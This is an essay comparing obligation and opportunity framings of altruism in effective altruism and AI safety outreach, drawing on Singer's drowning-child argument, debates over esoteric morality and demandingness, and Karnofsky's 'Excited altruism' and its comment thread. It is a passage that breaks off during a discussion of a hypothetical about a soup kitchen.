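# Obligation and opportunity framings of altruism in recruitment and outreach

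## What the two appeals say and how they can be compared

Charities, student groups and career advisers in effective altruism and AI safety ask strangers to give money and sometimes to change careers. They can present the request as an obligation or as an opportunity. A fundraiser using the obligation framing might write, "A few thousand dollars can save a child's life. You can spare the money, so you ought to give it, and keeping it would be wrong." Using the opportunity framing, the same fundraiser might write, "A few thousand dollars can save a child's life. Hardly anyone in history has had a chance like that, and it is yours if you want it." A career adviser can likewise ask for the same change of job by writing "Advanced AI could do terrible harm and you have the skills to help prevent it, so you must" or "Advanced AI could do terrible harm, you have the skills to help prevent it, and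 few careers are as interesting."

An obligation framing, or duty framing, presents helping as morally required, so that not helping is wrong. An opportunity framing presents helping as something valuable and exciting that one may decline without doing wrong. Within each pair of messages, the facts and the size of the request are the same, and the only difference is whether refusing is presented as wrong. The best-known obligation appeal is the philosopher Peter Singer's comparison of a child in distant poverty with a child drowning in a nearby pond. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for the opportunity framing in "Excited altruism", a 2013 essay on the GiveWell blog.

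Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and then doing it. The name also refers to the movement around that project. Its supporters start from the differences between charities. According to the movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources. AI safety work is research, policy and other work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. The field is small, which explains the interest in recruiting. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it has the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022. Of the 1,100, 600 do technical work. *Building the field of AI safety*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that an hour spent developing talent well can make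 many hours of direct work possible.

Some people whom recruiters approach will have heard of the movement from its opponents. In September, Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026) reported that leading voices in the Trump administration were attacking it. Two months later, AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) described accusations of cult-like behaviour and alarmism. If a listener has heard the movement described this way, a recruiter who opens with what morality requires probably starts at a disadvantage.

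### Required, optional, exciting

An act is obligatory if it would be wrong not to do it. Philosophers call an act supererogatory when it is good to do but morality does not require it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) dates the modern discussion to 1958, when J. O. Urmson pointed out that the usual sorting of acts into obligatory, permitted and forbidden leaves out such acts. For example, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others does something far better than merely permitted, but nobody could blame him for holding back.

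In *The Duty to Give to the World's Poor*, an extract from his 1979 book *Practical Ethics*, Singer (2013) rejects the conventional view that helping the very poor is "praiseworthy to do, but not wrong to omit". His objection concerns the moral status of the act, not how anyone feels while giving.

Calling an act an "opportunity" suggests that it is exciting as well as optional. An exciting chance that one may decline is usually supererogatory, but many supererogatory acts are grim, as the grenade example shows. The difference can matter to a listener. *The Threat Response to Effective Altruism*, an essay that advises presenting EA as a kind of hobby, drew a reply from a reader who had become vegetarian and begun monthly donations partly because of EA arguments. Neither talk of maximising the good nor the hobby framing had worked on this reader, who was moved instead by the thought that one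 would not be evil for doing no more, but might still want to. One reader's account proves little about readers in general. But an experiment that compares "you must" with "what an exciting chance" changes both the requirement and the mood, so its result cannot show which of them caused any difference.

The two descriptions are also compatible. Effective Altruism Concepts, a short online glossary, notes that one can think improving other people's lives is both a moral obligation and an exciting opportunity. A surgeon on call, for example, has to come in when the phone rings, and may love the work. One can also reject both descriptions, as the AI safety researcher Nate Soares did in a 2015 essay. He thought that self-imposed duty was harmful and that talk of exciting opportunities misrepresented the stakes.

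Real appeals often mix the two. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, discussed AI careers in its *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* (May 2026). He described gratitude and something like amazement at being able to play any part in the matter, and the relief of "doing my part", a phrase that suggests duty and fair shares. He thought pure excitement about AI was badly mistaken. The publisher's description of *80,000 Hours*, Todd's 2026 career guide, is closer to a plain opportunity framing, in which choosing a career well gives you a more rewarding life while you help with the world's problems.

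*Moral obligation and moral opportunity*, an essay about inviting people into AI safety, uses numbers to state the difference more exactly. Its author compares three people, one who works on an EA cause, one who gardens and one who commits murder, and assigns their conduct values of 10, 0 and −100. Subtracting 10 from each gives 0, −10 and −110. This preserves the ranking and the gaps, and the two sets are equivalent in the mathematics of choice, but they feel very different to a person who takes zero to mean "acceptable". Under the first set, an ordinary life like the gardener's is fine and the EA worker has done something extra, whereas under the second the gardener is failing. The author finds the first set emotionally better and expects it to be healthier for a community, but admits to having only impressions and anecdotes as evidence.

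A reader of the essay called this a trick. If a community respects people who take up "moral opportunities" but not those who decline, newcomers will see what they must do to count as good people. Homework could likewise be called an opportunity to pass a course. The objection is serious for a local group, whose members meet often and care what the others think of them. It applies much less to someone reading a donation page written by people he will never meet, so experiments on strangers are poorly suited to detecting the effect.

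### Whether there is a duty, what to say, and what moves people

Arguments about the two framings conflate three questions: whether there is a duty to help (justification), what a recruiter should tell other people (message), and what keeps someone helping on an ordinary working day (motive).

Soares rejected the duty view partly because he thought guilt and shame motivate people badly. When the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, reposted his *Altruistic Motivations* in January 2019, a commenter, bmg, objected that the essay blurred two questions: whether we have obligations to others, and which way of framing EA to oneself is most productive or easiest to live with. Guilt may well be a poor motivator, bmg wrote, but this has no bearing on whether the obligations exist. People who say that we ought to help others normally say it because they believe it is true, not because they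 find obligation a useful framing.

The comment is right, and it limits what either side can conclude from the evidence. Singer's argument would be no weaker if duty messages turned out to raise less money, and it could be sound without persuading anyone to donate.

Singer himself accepts the separation. He considered the objection that his standard was so high that people would give up on it. He replied that this, if true, would be a reason to advocate a lower standard in public, but would not show that people owe less. Henry Sidgwick, an earlier utilitarian, allowed that it may be right to do, and privately recommend, what it would be wrong to advocate openly. *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, a set of excerpts, includes the passage. Bernard Williams attacked the doctrine as "government house" morality, fit for colonial officials who set simple rules for the people they governed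 and exempted themselves.

Singer suggested a tenth of one's income as the public standard. In 2023, Walker asked him in *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets* whether that figure was an instance of Sidgwick's doctrine. Singer agreed that it was, assuming that asking for a tenth raises more in total than asking for everything one can spare. He added that anyone who questioned the figure should get a frank answer, and that he had since moved to a sliding scale that reaches a third of income for high earners.

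A speaker might accept Singer's argument in full and believe that she and her audience owe far more than a tenth of their incomes. She asks them for a tenth and calls it a chance to do something remarkable, because she expects that to raise the most money. She herself donates every month because she enjoys reading about charities and picking one. Her justification is a duty, her message is an opportunity, and her motive is pleasure. These are consistent, but she would be saying something she believes to be false if she told the audience that giving nothing was fine. If she were asked in a survey whether she sees altruism as a duty or an opportunity, her answer would depend on which of the three she had in mind.

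The mismatch can also run the other way. The EA Forum reference entry *Excited vs. obligatory altruism* gives Brian Tomasik as an example of an effective altruist who is deeply moved by a sense of duty, although he thinks there is ultimately no reason to be altruistic beyond personal inclination.

### Guilt, and the size of the request

Critics of the duty appeal often mention obligation and guilt together. A guilt appeal is designed to make people feel guilty so that they act, but an obligation framing need not be a guilt appeal. For example, a letter from the tax office states an obligation but makes few people feel guilty. A photograph of a hungry child beside the price of a restaurant dinner can produce guilt without stating any obligation. Findings about guilt appeals, and the complaint that guilt motivates badly, are therefore only indirect evidence about statements of duty.

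Messages also differ in demandingness, which is how strongly they say that the reader is required to act, and in size, which is how much they ask for. Demandingness rises from "you can give" to "you should give" to "you are obligated to give". Demandingness and size vary separately, so a message can be very demanding about a small amount ("you are obligated to give one dollar") or suggest a large gift without requiring it ("you could, if you liked, give away half your income"). Singer asked for a tenth, much less than he thinks people owe, but he demanded it strongly, writing that "we do wrong if we do less".

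He worried that the size of the demand would put people off, because they might conclude that since they could not do all that morality required, they need not bother to give at all. He wrote that he had little evidence for this, but that discussions with students and others had led him to think it might happen. Strong wording could also put people off, if readers dislike being told what to do even when the sum is trivial. A message backfires when a stronger demand produces less of the behaviour demanded. To show that the wording causes this, an experiment has to hold the sum fixed and change only the wording.

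### Recruitment, wellbeing and retention

Galef (2017), in *Are you motivated by obligation, or opportunity?*, called it an empirical question which approach produces the most good, and offered everyday evidence for each. Feeling obligated can be punishing and lead to anxiety or burnout that leaves a person less able to help. But people wait their turn in line, pick up their litter and do their share of the chores mostly because they feel obliged, and hardly anyone finds these things exciting. Both observations are fair, but they concern different results, since burnout affects people who have already committed themselves and the litter example is about whether people act at all.

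The two appeals can be compared on three separate outcomes. Recruitment is the share of people who act on a message by donating, signing up or applying. Wellbeing is how those who join fare afterwards, which matters for their own sake and for their work. Retention is the share of recruits still engaged after a stated time.

A message can recruit more people but retain fewer of them. Suppose that 1,000 people read a duty message and 50 join, of whom a fifth are still active five years later. Another 1,000 read an opportunity message and 30 join, of whom half are still active. The duty message recruited two-thirds more people, but after five years it has 10 active members, compared with 15 for the opportunity message. These numbers are invented, and could as easily have shown the duty message recruiting fewer people and keeping them longer. An experiment that ends on the day people read the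 message cannot measure how long they stay. Wellbeing also has to be measured separately from retention, since people may stay in work that makes them miserable because they believe they have no right to leave.

Comparing the recruits with one another is also difficult. If the 50 who answered the duty message were more anxious a year later than the 30 who answered the other, the talk of duty might have made them so, or anxious people might be more inclined to answer a call to duty. The second explanation is a selection effect, a difference that arises because different people joined, not because anyone treated them differently. Randomly assigning readers to messages does not remove this effect from a comparison among joiners, because readers still decide whether to join.

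Most of the direct experiments on these messages have measured small donations, so they are evidence about a particular kind of recruitment. Giving away a few dollars takes seconds, and the donor has no time to burn out or drift away. The route into AI safety that Todd recommends in the 80,000 Hours interview takes months of introductory reading, a course, conversations with people at the organisations one hopes to join, a portfolio project and many applications, and an employer still has to say yes. By then, the message that first caught the applicant's attention is one influence among many, and it could have faded entirely or become the reason the person kept going.

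## Peter Singer's drowning child: the appeal to duty

Peter Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would have cost an estimated £464 million, and donors had given about £65 million in total. Britain had given more than most countries, but its £14.75 million was about a twentieth of what it had already spent on developing Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Most people in rich countries had given little or nothing and saw nothing wrong with that. Singer set out to show that they were mistaken. His example of a child drowning in a pond is the subject of David Edmonds's book *Death in a Shallow Pond* (2025).

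### From the pond to a duty

Singer did not number his premises. The *Study Guide* to the article on Utilitarianism.net, an online textbook, separates four, which it calls badness, preventability, insignificant sacrifice and the rescue principle. In that order, they are:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. We can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving money to relief organisations.
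3. We can give the money without sacrificing anything nearly as important.
4. If we can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought, morally, to do it".

It follows that we ought to give. Singer did not defend the first premise, and told readers who disagreed with it to read no further. The second and third are largely matters of fact, so the fourth is the main moral claim. A sacrifice has comparable importance if it means causing something else comparably bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to promote a comparable good. Singer wrote that if he walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning in it, he ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant and the child's death would be very bad.

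The fourth premise is the strong version of his principle. The moderate version requires us to prevent something very bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Suppose a father can pay either for his daughter's music lessons or for treatment that would save a stranger's child. If he thinks the lessons are morally significant, he may keep paying for them under the moderate principle, but not under the strong one, because music lessons matter much less than a life. The same reasoning applies to each further purchase, until giving more would cause him and his family as much suffering as it relieved. Singer called this the level of marginal utility, and for a donor in 1971 it meant living almost as poorly as a Bengali refugee. He thought the strong principle was correct. He included the moderate one only to show that even a premise he considered undeniable would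 change our way of life, since people who followed it would stop spending on trivia and the consumer society might disappear.

Neither principle depends on how far away the child is or how many other people could help. Singer argued that someone who sees others standing idle around the pond is no less obliged to wade in. He also considered the argument that if everyone in comfortable circumstances gave £5, there would be enough for the refugees, so nobody owes more than £5. That conclusion would hold if everyone did give £5, but they do not, so a person who gives more still prevents more suffering.

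Singer applied his rescue principle to new clothes to argue that giving to famine relief is a duty, not charity. Someone who buys clothes to look well dressed, and not to keep warm, could wear the old ones and give the money to famine relief. Singer argued that this gift is not generosity and that it is wrong not to make it, although most people would call it generous and see nothing wrong with buying the clothes. He used "obligation" simply as the noun for "ought", but "ought" can be weaker in everyday speech, as when we tell friends that they ought to see a film without thinking it wrong to stay at home. The drowning child example uses the stronger sense, because a man who walks past the child has done something wrong. If the rescue principle explains why, then the person who buys the clothes has done wrong for the same reason. Singer allowed that some other acts may be good but optional.

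A listener can resist the argument by finding a narrower principle that explains the pond case equally well, such as a duty to help in sudden emergencies or to help people one can see. The *Study Guide* lists emergencies and salience among the standard objections, along with the repeated demand to help.

### Why the argument recruits

Singer's argument starts from the listener's own judgment. In *The Life You Can Save*, his 2009 book for general readers (revised in 2019), he describes how he introduces global poverty to his students. He asks what a passer-by should do about the child in the pond, and they say he should save her. He asks about the ruined shoes and being late for work, and they dismiss the question. By the time he turns to donations, they have said in front of the class that a pair of shoes is no excuse for letting a child die. They then need only treat similar cases alike,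 and don't have to accept a moral theory or Singer's authority.

The method also works for larger sums. In another of Singer's examples, Bob is close to retirement and has put most of his savings into a rare Bugatti that he cannot insure. A runaway train is heading for a child, and Bob can save the child by diverting the train onto the siding where he parked the car. Anyone who thinks Bob should throw the switch has agreed that a life matters more than a comfortable retirement.

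Singer's argument is an obligation framing, and in places it comes close to a guilt appeal. He asks readers whether, by spending money on things they do not need, they are "leaving a child to die, a child you could have saved". But in the preface to the same book he promises suggestions for giving that will leave most people happier and more fulfilled, which sounds much more like an opportunity framing.

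The argument has reached a very large audience. Murphy, in *So How Much Should I Give?*, counts more than thirty-five anthologies that have reprinted the 1972 article. *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* credits the article with inspiring the modern effective giving movement. It was published by Giving What We Can, which is part of that movement and whose members pledge a share of their income to effective charities. Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, quotes the philosopher Leif Wenar, a critic of effective altruism, who calls the pond the most famous argument in modern philosophy. Schliesser adds that philosophers find effective altruism hard to abandon because they are so susceptible to the pond. These sources don't measure how many people gave because of the argument, or how many the same teachers would have persuaded by presenting giving as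 an opportunity.

Singer's students are divided in how they respond to an appeal to consistency. He tells them about people who gave a kidney to a stranger. These donors put the risk of dying at about 1 in 4,000 and reasoned that refusing would mean valuing their own lives 4,000 times as highly as a stranger's. Some students reply that perhaps they do value their own lives that highly, and some of these are comfortable with that. A few begin to think seriously about donating. Singer knows of one person who gave a kidney because of his online course, and of four others whom his writing influenced. He has made his case for giving to thousands of students, so very large sacrifices seem to be rare even among people who hear him out, though giving a kidney is much more frightening than giving money.

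### Refusing the conclusion, or being crushed by it

Someone who believes that he must save the child and that there is nothing wrong with spending money on holidays can become consistent by giving up either belief. He may start donating, or he may decide that global poverty is not like the pond. Schliesser gives reasons for the second choice. He argues that the pond may be a good model for our immediate duties, but that it leaves out the organisations between donor and recipient, the political institutions that keep people poor, and the history of how the child came to be in the water. South Korea grew rich within a generation, and he doubts that foreign charity had much to do with it. These are serious points about aid, though they are also convenient for anyone who would rather not give.

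Other listeners accept the conclusion but cannot live with it. In *Moral Renegades*, a review of Larissa MacFarquhar's *Strangers Drowning*, Simpson (2016) points out that in real life there is always someone else to rescue, so people must decide how much of their resources to spend on rescues before keeping something back for a life of their own. MacFarquhar's book profiles people who try to live as morally as they can. One couple adopted 22 disadvantaged children and came close to breakdown when, despite their best efforts, they could not keep all of them safe and happy. Others in the book do very well, including a midwife in rural Nicaragua who won the admiration of her community. MacFarquhar chose her subjects because they were extreme, so the book cannot show how often a strong sense of duty harms people.

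Michael Schur, creator of the television comedy *The Good Place*, describes a milder mixture of reactions in his foreword to *The Life You Can Save*. He expects readers to feel awe at people who give away their fortunes or kidneys, then feel ashamed, then suspect that these people are nuts, and then get angry at a philosopher who objects to their own comfortable bathrobes. Schur welcomes the discomfort because it drives out complacency, but he reassures readers that they need not give up a kidney or go bankrupt, only ask whether they could do a little more.

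Philosophers disagree about whether morality could demand as much as Singer thinks. Liam Murphy and Kwame Anthony Appiah hold that each affluent person owes only a fair share of what it would take to end extreme poverty. This is a more developed form of the £5 argument. In *Oughts and Cans*, Lichtenberg (2010) agrees that reducing poverty is morally imperative but doubts that "duty" and "obligation" are the right words for our responsibility.

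### Asking for less than people owe

In 1972, Singer considered whether asking for a great deal might backfire. Sidgwick and Urmson had argued that a basic moral code must not go far beyond the capacities of ordinary people, or they will stop complying with it. Singer's deliberately crude version of their argument was that if we tell people to refrain from murder and to give away everything they do not really need, they will do neither. Where to draw the line between the required and the merely good was, he thought, a very difficult empirical question, but he gave reasons for drawing it high. He argued that what people are likely to do depends heavily on what those around them do and expect. Where a rich man who gives 5 per cent of his income counts as most generous, a proposal that everyone should give half sounds absurd, but it might not in a society with higher standards. He thought a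 general breakdown of morality was unlikely, and that ending famine was worth the risk.

Singer later accepted that a lower public standard might do more good, and *The Life You Can Save* contains both a lower standard and a stricter one. He argues that to be good people we must give until giving more would sacrifice something nearly as important as the harm we could prevent. But in 2009 he asked for "roughly 5 percent of annual income" from the financially comfortable and rather more from the very rich, according to *The Ethics of Giving*, a review in The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Someone earning $60,000 would give $3,000 a year under the lower standard and many times as much under the stricter one.

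Singer explains why he asks for less in his account of Paul Farmer, a doctor who co-founded the medical charity Partners in Health. Farmer took no holidays and would hike for hours to see a patient in rural Haiti, but he encouraged his colleagues to take holidays and did not reproach people for buying luxuries if they also gave something to the poor. Jim Kim, another founder, wanted Farmer to inspire people but thought that nobody could tell them to be like him, because the poor cannot wait for enough people like him to come along. Singer concludes that more people may live up to a lower standard.

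Whether asking for less raises more money depends on how many more people comply. If a fundraiser asks 100 people who each earn $60,000 for half their income and three agree, she raises $90,000. If she asks for 5 per cent and 40 agree, she raises $120,000. But if five people had agreed to give half, she would have raised $150,000. These numbers are invented, and Singer did not have real ones.

A standard can also be too low to achieve much. *Why Ten Percent?* (Berg, 2023) quotes an interview in which William MacAskill, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, defended its standard pledge of a tenth. He called the figure arbitrary, but thought that people who agree to give 1 per cent are probably giving that much already, whereas a tenth is achievable and makes a real difference. Singer still makes his 1972 point about the influence of other people. According to *A Call to Aid the World's Poor*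 in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, he wants donors to publicise their giving, even if it feels self-promotional, so that helping the needy becomes normal and expected. Fundraisers could then ask for more.

### Is the lower standard honest?

Singer and the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek have argued that what one should advocate can differ from what is true. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, and telling the public what morality requires is itself an act with results. In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) therefore side with Sidgwick against Williams. They think accepting Sidgwick's view helps explain why we should be consequentialists even while we disapprove of some of consequentialism's implications. Sidgwick also concluded that utilitarians should keep the doctrine of secrecy itself secret.

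Brad Hooker, whose theory they had attacked, replied in *Publicity in morality* (2010). He defended the requirement that moral rules be suitable for everyone to know, teach and use in justifying their conduct to others. This requirement has practical value for recruiters. A recruiter who asks for 5 per cent because she expects her listener to balk at what she believes morality demands will find it awkward to explain the figure if he asks where it came from.

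The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Singer and the Noble Lie*, accuses Singer of retreating to about a tenth because the real implications of utilitarianism alienate listeners. Caplan is right about the motive, which Singer has acknowledged. But "lie" is too strong, because Singer published the full standard in 1972 and again in the book that asks for 5 per cent. The word would better fit a movement that showed newcomers only the pledge and denied that there was anything more. In an exchange under *Morality is still demanding*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, one participant thought that effective altruism's leaders had helped its early growth by denying that it was demanding. Another asked whether this meant that the leaders had lied and people had believed them. Sebo (2024), in *Esoteric Altruism*, suggests that effective altruism may be more vulnerable than utilitarianism to objections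 about esoteric morality, because it is a practical project and not a moral theory.

Utilitarians can also narrow the gap without hiding their views. *The Demandingness Objection*, a chapter of the Utilitarianism.net textbook, separates what would be best from whom to blame. Blaming people whenever they fail to do the most good would probably have bad consequences, so utilitarians do not recommend it. A recruiter who agrees can say openly that giving half would be better than giving a twentieth, and that she will not blame anyone for giving a twentieth. But this gives up much of the force of Singer's claim that keeping the rest is wrong.

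### Do high demands put people off?

The case for a lower public standard depends on the claim that high demands repel people. Sachs (2019) reviewed the evidence in *Demanding the demanding* and concluded that we should not be at all confident that they do. He called for more studies (the direct tests of whether demands backfire mostly concern small donations) and tentatively proposed that people who accept a demanding moral theory will come close to living up to it.

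Sachs based the proposal on research into cheating. *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (Mazar, Amir and Ariely, 2008) reported six experiments on how people reconcile wanting to profit with wanting to think of themselves as honest. In the work Sachs relies on, people took a test and could cheat for a small bonus. They cheated consistently, but only by a little. Mazar and colleagues explain that a little dishonesty brings some profit without changing how people see themselves. In a passage that Blattman, a development economist, quotes on his blog, Ariely says that people cheat up to the point where they would start to feel bad about it, a limit he calls the "personal fudge factor".

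Sachs expects something similar with giving. Suppose a woman accepts that she owes half her income. She might give 45 per cent and still think herself a decent person, but she could hardly think so if she gave 5 per cent. If she had accepted a standard of a tenth, she might have stopped at 8 or 9 per cent with an equally clear conscience. So raising the standard should raise what people give, as long as they accept it.

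But the theory covers only people who accept the standard, and Singer worries about how many will. In the invented example, three people in 100 agreed to give half. If each of the three fudged and gave 45 per cent, the fundraiser would lose $9,000 of her $90,000. The fudge factor doesn't predict what the other 97 would do if she asked them for half.

Berg doubts that the theory holds even for people who accept the standard. She argues that if people will cheat for ten cents once, they may fudge much more, or refuse, when the standard is very demanding and lasts a lifetime. Sachs recognises this possibility himself, and Berg notes how few studies he cites in her review of *Effective Altruism: Philosophical Issues*, which contains his chapter. Her objection is strong, because an honest test-taker gives up a few cents, while an honest donor who accepts Singer's principle gives up most of what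 she earns every year. Test-takers also generally know beforehand that cheating is wrong, whereas most people do not believe it is wrong to keep their money.

The objection does not show that high demands repel people, nor does Berg claim it does. She thinks the evidence that asking for more than a tenth would be counterproductive is too weak to justify asking for only a tenth. She concludes that effective altruism probably is, or ought to be, more demanding than some of its proponents say.

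Singer concluded in 1972 that, as the world then stood, we ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering, so his argument applies to jobs as well as money. But a career change is harder to scale down than a donation. A donor who accepts that she owes half her income can give 45 per cent, and a fundraiser who fears a refusal can ask for 5 per cent. Someone asked to leave her job for AI safety research will usually either leave or stay, and a recruiter who wants to ask for less has to ask for something different, such as taking an evening course.

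## Holden Karnofsky's "Excited altruism": the appeal to opportunity

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky did not think of his career change as a duty or a sacrifice, though Singer's argument seems to demand such changes. He explained why in August 2013, in reply to critics of how GiveWell was choosing its causes.

GiveWell and Good Ventures, a foundation that worked closely with it, were then deciding which causes to take up. According to GiveWell's *Effective altruism* (2013), the advice they heard most often was to "choose what you're passionate about". When they said they would rather look for the causes where they could do the most good, many people doubted that a commitment based on analysis would be genuine or robust. The columnist David Brooks had a similar worry about people who take lucrative jobs to give the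 money away. He thought that someone who chose a profession for a faraway good, without an everyday passion for the work, might end up loving humanity in general but not the people nearby.

### A passion for doing the most good

Karnofsky replied a week later in GiveWell's *Excited altruism* that effective altruism was itself his passion. The critics had imagined that effective altruists suppressed their passions for particular causes for the sake of reason. Karnofsky wrote that he could not say how exciting he found a cause without asking how important it was and how many other funders already supported it, and that he would have trouble staying interested in one cause if he could do more good by switching to another. If ten foundations funded research on one disease and none funded research on another that killed as many people, Karnofsky would find the second disease more exciting, though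 someone whose mother had died of the first probably would not.

Karnofsky said that starting GiveWell had involved "no sacrifice whatsoever". He and Hassenfeld found the work more interesting and motivating than finance, and better for meeting people they felt close to. Their pay cuts had not much affected how they lived. To readers who could not believe that anyone gets excited about altruism, he pointed out that people get excited about bird-watching, stamp-collecting and a great variety of religious practices, many of which seem strange to outsiders. He compared himself to an athlete who cannot be satisfied after holding something back, but he applied this only to the hours he gave to altruism. He was not willing to give up everything else he enjoyed for it.

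An appeal to excitement can become an appeal to self-interest, a risk the earlier GiveWell post addresses. According to the post, effective altruists may believe that giving benefits the giver, but they cannot make that their main goal, and they often take pride in refusing a moving appeal from a less effective charity. Any emotional reward has to come from focusing on results. A recruiter who follows Karnofsky can therefore honestly offer excitement only to people who care, or might come to care, how much good they do.

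### One man's report and a forecast about others

Karnofsky knew his own feelings best, and he believed that many people in the movement shared them. Nick Beckstead, who had followed effective altruism for several years, commented that he did and that many others seemed to. Karnofsky's forecast that more people outside the movement would come to share his interest is much less certain. He admitted he was surprised at how few people did, but expected their number to grow because the world was becoming richer, more unequal and better at transmitting information. Anyone with a spare $100 could now find out how fortunate they were and how much the money could do. He hoped they would act out of excitement rather than guilt.

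These trends do not favour excitement over duty, because Singer's argument also becomes easier to make as people grow richer and better informed. Karnofsky came close to making that argument himself when he wrote that inequality was reaching levels that "seem to compel action". The comparison with hobbies also gives the excitement framing little support. It shows that people can love unusual things, but most people never take up bird-watching, even if an enthusiast describes it well.

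A commenter called Kerry asked whether Karnofsky was an outlier, and doubted that arguments move people to act. Karnofsky agreed that his values were unusual, though he did not know how unusual. He thought advocates could still bring in more people through social ties and by making it clearer how exciting effective altruism can be. He agreed with another commenter, Kris Zyp, that passions are not fixed, so a campaign can try to change what excites people. He also wrote that advocates would win over more people by conveying this excitement than by relying exclusively on intellectual reasoning. He may well be right, but he did not compare excitement with an appeal to duty, and he had no data on either comparison.

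Another reader, Samuel, suspected that Karnofsky was enthusiastic because he spent his days among able people who shared his values, while the typical GiveWell donor might have no friends who did. Karnofsky answered that he had felt the same in GiveWell's first full-time year, when it consisted of him and Hassenfeld in different cities with very few followers. His reply answers the suspicion about himself, but not the point about donors. One donor in the same discussion traced much of his excitement to the Against Malaria Foundation, which tells its supporters where their money goes and how many people it protects. He might have been less excited by the same gift without such reports.

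### Is there really no sacrifice?

Several readers doubted this part of the essay most. A commenter called Sam found it far more satisfying to help someone in person than to send money to GiveWell's top charities, so choosing the distant charity meant overruling his emotions. Ian Turner replied that volunteering at a soup kitchen was like drinking sugary soda, which is pleasant in the moment but worse for long-term happiness than eating vegetables. Karnofsky preferred to compare effective giving to sport. A basketball player may be in pain and tempted to go home and watch television, but playing on brings rewards such as pride, and Karnofsky did not consider it even a partial sacrifice.

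Maxwell Fritz thought it disingenuous, or at least off-putting, to tell people that they would give up nothing. Jason Trigg, who worked in finance to earn money to donate, had said that he wouldn't know how to spend a large amount of money. Fritz expected most readers either to disbelieve Trigg or to conclude that effective altruism was for people unlike themselves. He would instead tell people that they would make some sacrifice but also gain something, and that the effect on others makes the sacrifice worthwhile.

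Part of this disagreement is about words. In *Altruism isn't about sacrifice*, the donor Jeff Kaufman discusses a critic who complained that Singer's altruism involves "salary sacrifice and nothing more". Kaufman suggests that the critic takes altruism to mean making substantial sacrifices for others, whereas he takes it to mean working to benefit them. "Sacrifice" is also ambiguous. Karnofsky saw no sacrifice in giving up pay because he was better off overall, while Fritz would count the lost pay as a sacrifice.

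But they also disagree about the facts, and Fritz has the better case for most donors. Karnofsky left a job for one he liked more, whereas a nurse who keeps her job and gives away a tenth of her salary doesn't get more interesting work in return. "No sacrifice" is therefore more likely to be true of some career changes than of donations. It is also more likely to be true of founders, who choose their own projects, than of the people they later hire.

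Some committed people feel little excitement about altruism. In *do you take joy in effective altruism*, someone who had long given to charity and avoided factory-farmed meat reported that "It feels like a chore", though the same person enjoyed small favours, such as reaching the top shelf for an old lady. Chris Hennick asked under Karnofsky's essay whether effective altruism was the wrong path for people who are not excited by it and are motivated only by guilt and obligation. The reply he received on the GiveWell blog was that people should not generally choose to be miserable in order to be altruistic, and that he should give effective altruism less weight if that would make him happier. The advice is humane, but it also means that a movement relying on excitement would lose people like Hennick, who were already helping out of duty.

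### Wise, Sotala and the names of the two camps

Julia Wise published "Cheerfully" on her blog two months before Karnofsky's essay. Karnofsky cited her as someone who sees altruism as a source of joy, but "Cheerfully" is about a sacrifice she could not bear. She had decided not to have children because they would take time and money from better causes. She had always wanted to be a parent, and the decision made her bitter and miserable. She and Kaufman then set aside enough money to raise a child, and she became excited about the future again. She advised readers to find out what they could give up cheerfully, and to stop when something made them bitter. She borrowed the word from George Fox, the founder of the Quakers, who told his followers to "walk cheerfully over the world" although he had been jailed and beaten for his beliefs.

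Wise does not claim that helping is free. Singer reports in *Giving Cheerfully* that she and Kaufman were still giving away almost half their income after the change. He praised the more moderate course she had taken and called the couple's way of life "enjoyable and rewarding". Singer, the best-known advocate of duty, was thus pleased to present a life of heavy giving as attractive, and he did not reproach Wise for keeping money for a child.

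*Effective altruism as the most exciting cause in the world* (2014), by Kaj Sotala, used excitement as a recruiting message. Sotala thought that effective altruists had used it too little in their marketing, and that Karnofsky had not explained in detail why effective altruism was exciting. Sotala had grown up hearing that one person cannot do much about the world's problems, but he wrote that an ordinary worker who donates a tenth of her income can potentially save several lives a year. He added that someone who wants to do more can look for a high-impact career that suits her, perhaps as a civil servant, a journalist or a software engineer. She can also join the community's debates, where spotting a flaw in an argument may improve what everyone else does, and meet very interesting people.

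Sotala's message appeals to more people than Karnofsky's because a listener doesn't have to enjoy comparing causes. She may want a purpose, friends, or relief from feeling powerless. One reader was about to write that he would try this approach the next time he had to explain effective altruism, then changed "have to" to "get to". Enthusiasm can also lead to exaggeration, though. In 2015, Soares put the cost of saving a life at a few thousand dollars. At $3,000 a life, a person who earns $50,000 and gives away a tenth does something remarkable, but it would be an exaggeration to say she saves several lives a year, since the number is less than two.

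According to Galef, the names "obligation" and "opportunity" for the two camps come from a post by Luke Muehlhauser, another writer in the movement. In comments on the post, several of the movement's leaders discussed how common the opportunity view was in their circles. These comments are evidence about people who had already joined and stayed.

### The soup kitchen

Uri Katz, a sympathetic reader, wondered why Karnofsky conceded so much to the critics. Katz thought that following reason and being willing to make sacrifices were things to be proud of. He asked what Karnofsky would do if he woke up with a passion for helping in a soup kitchen and very little for his work at GiveWell, assuming that passion has no effect on productivity. Without that assumption, the question would be much easier, because a bored researcher usually does worse research, and this alone might justify a change of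 job.

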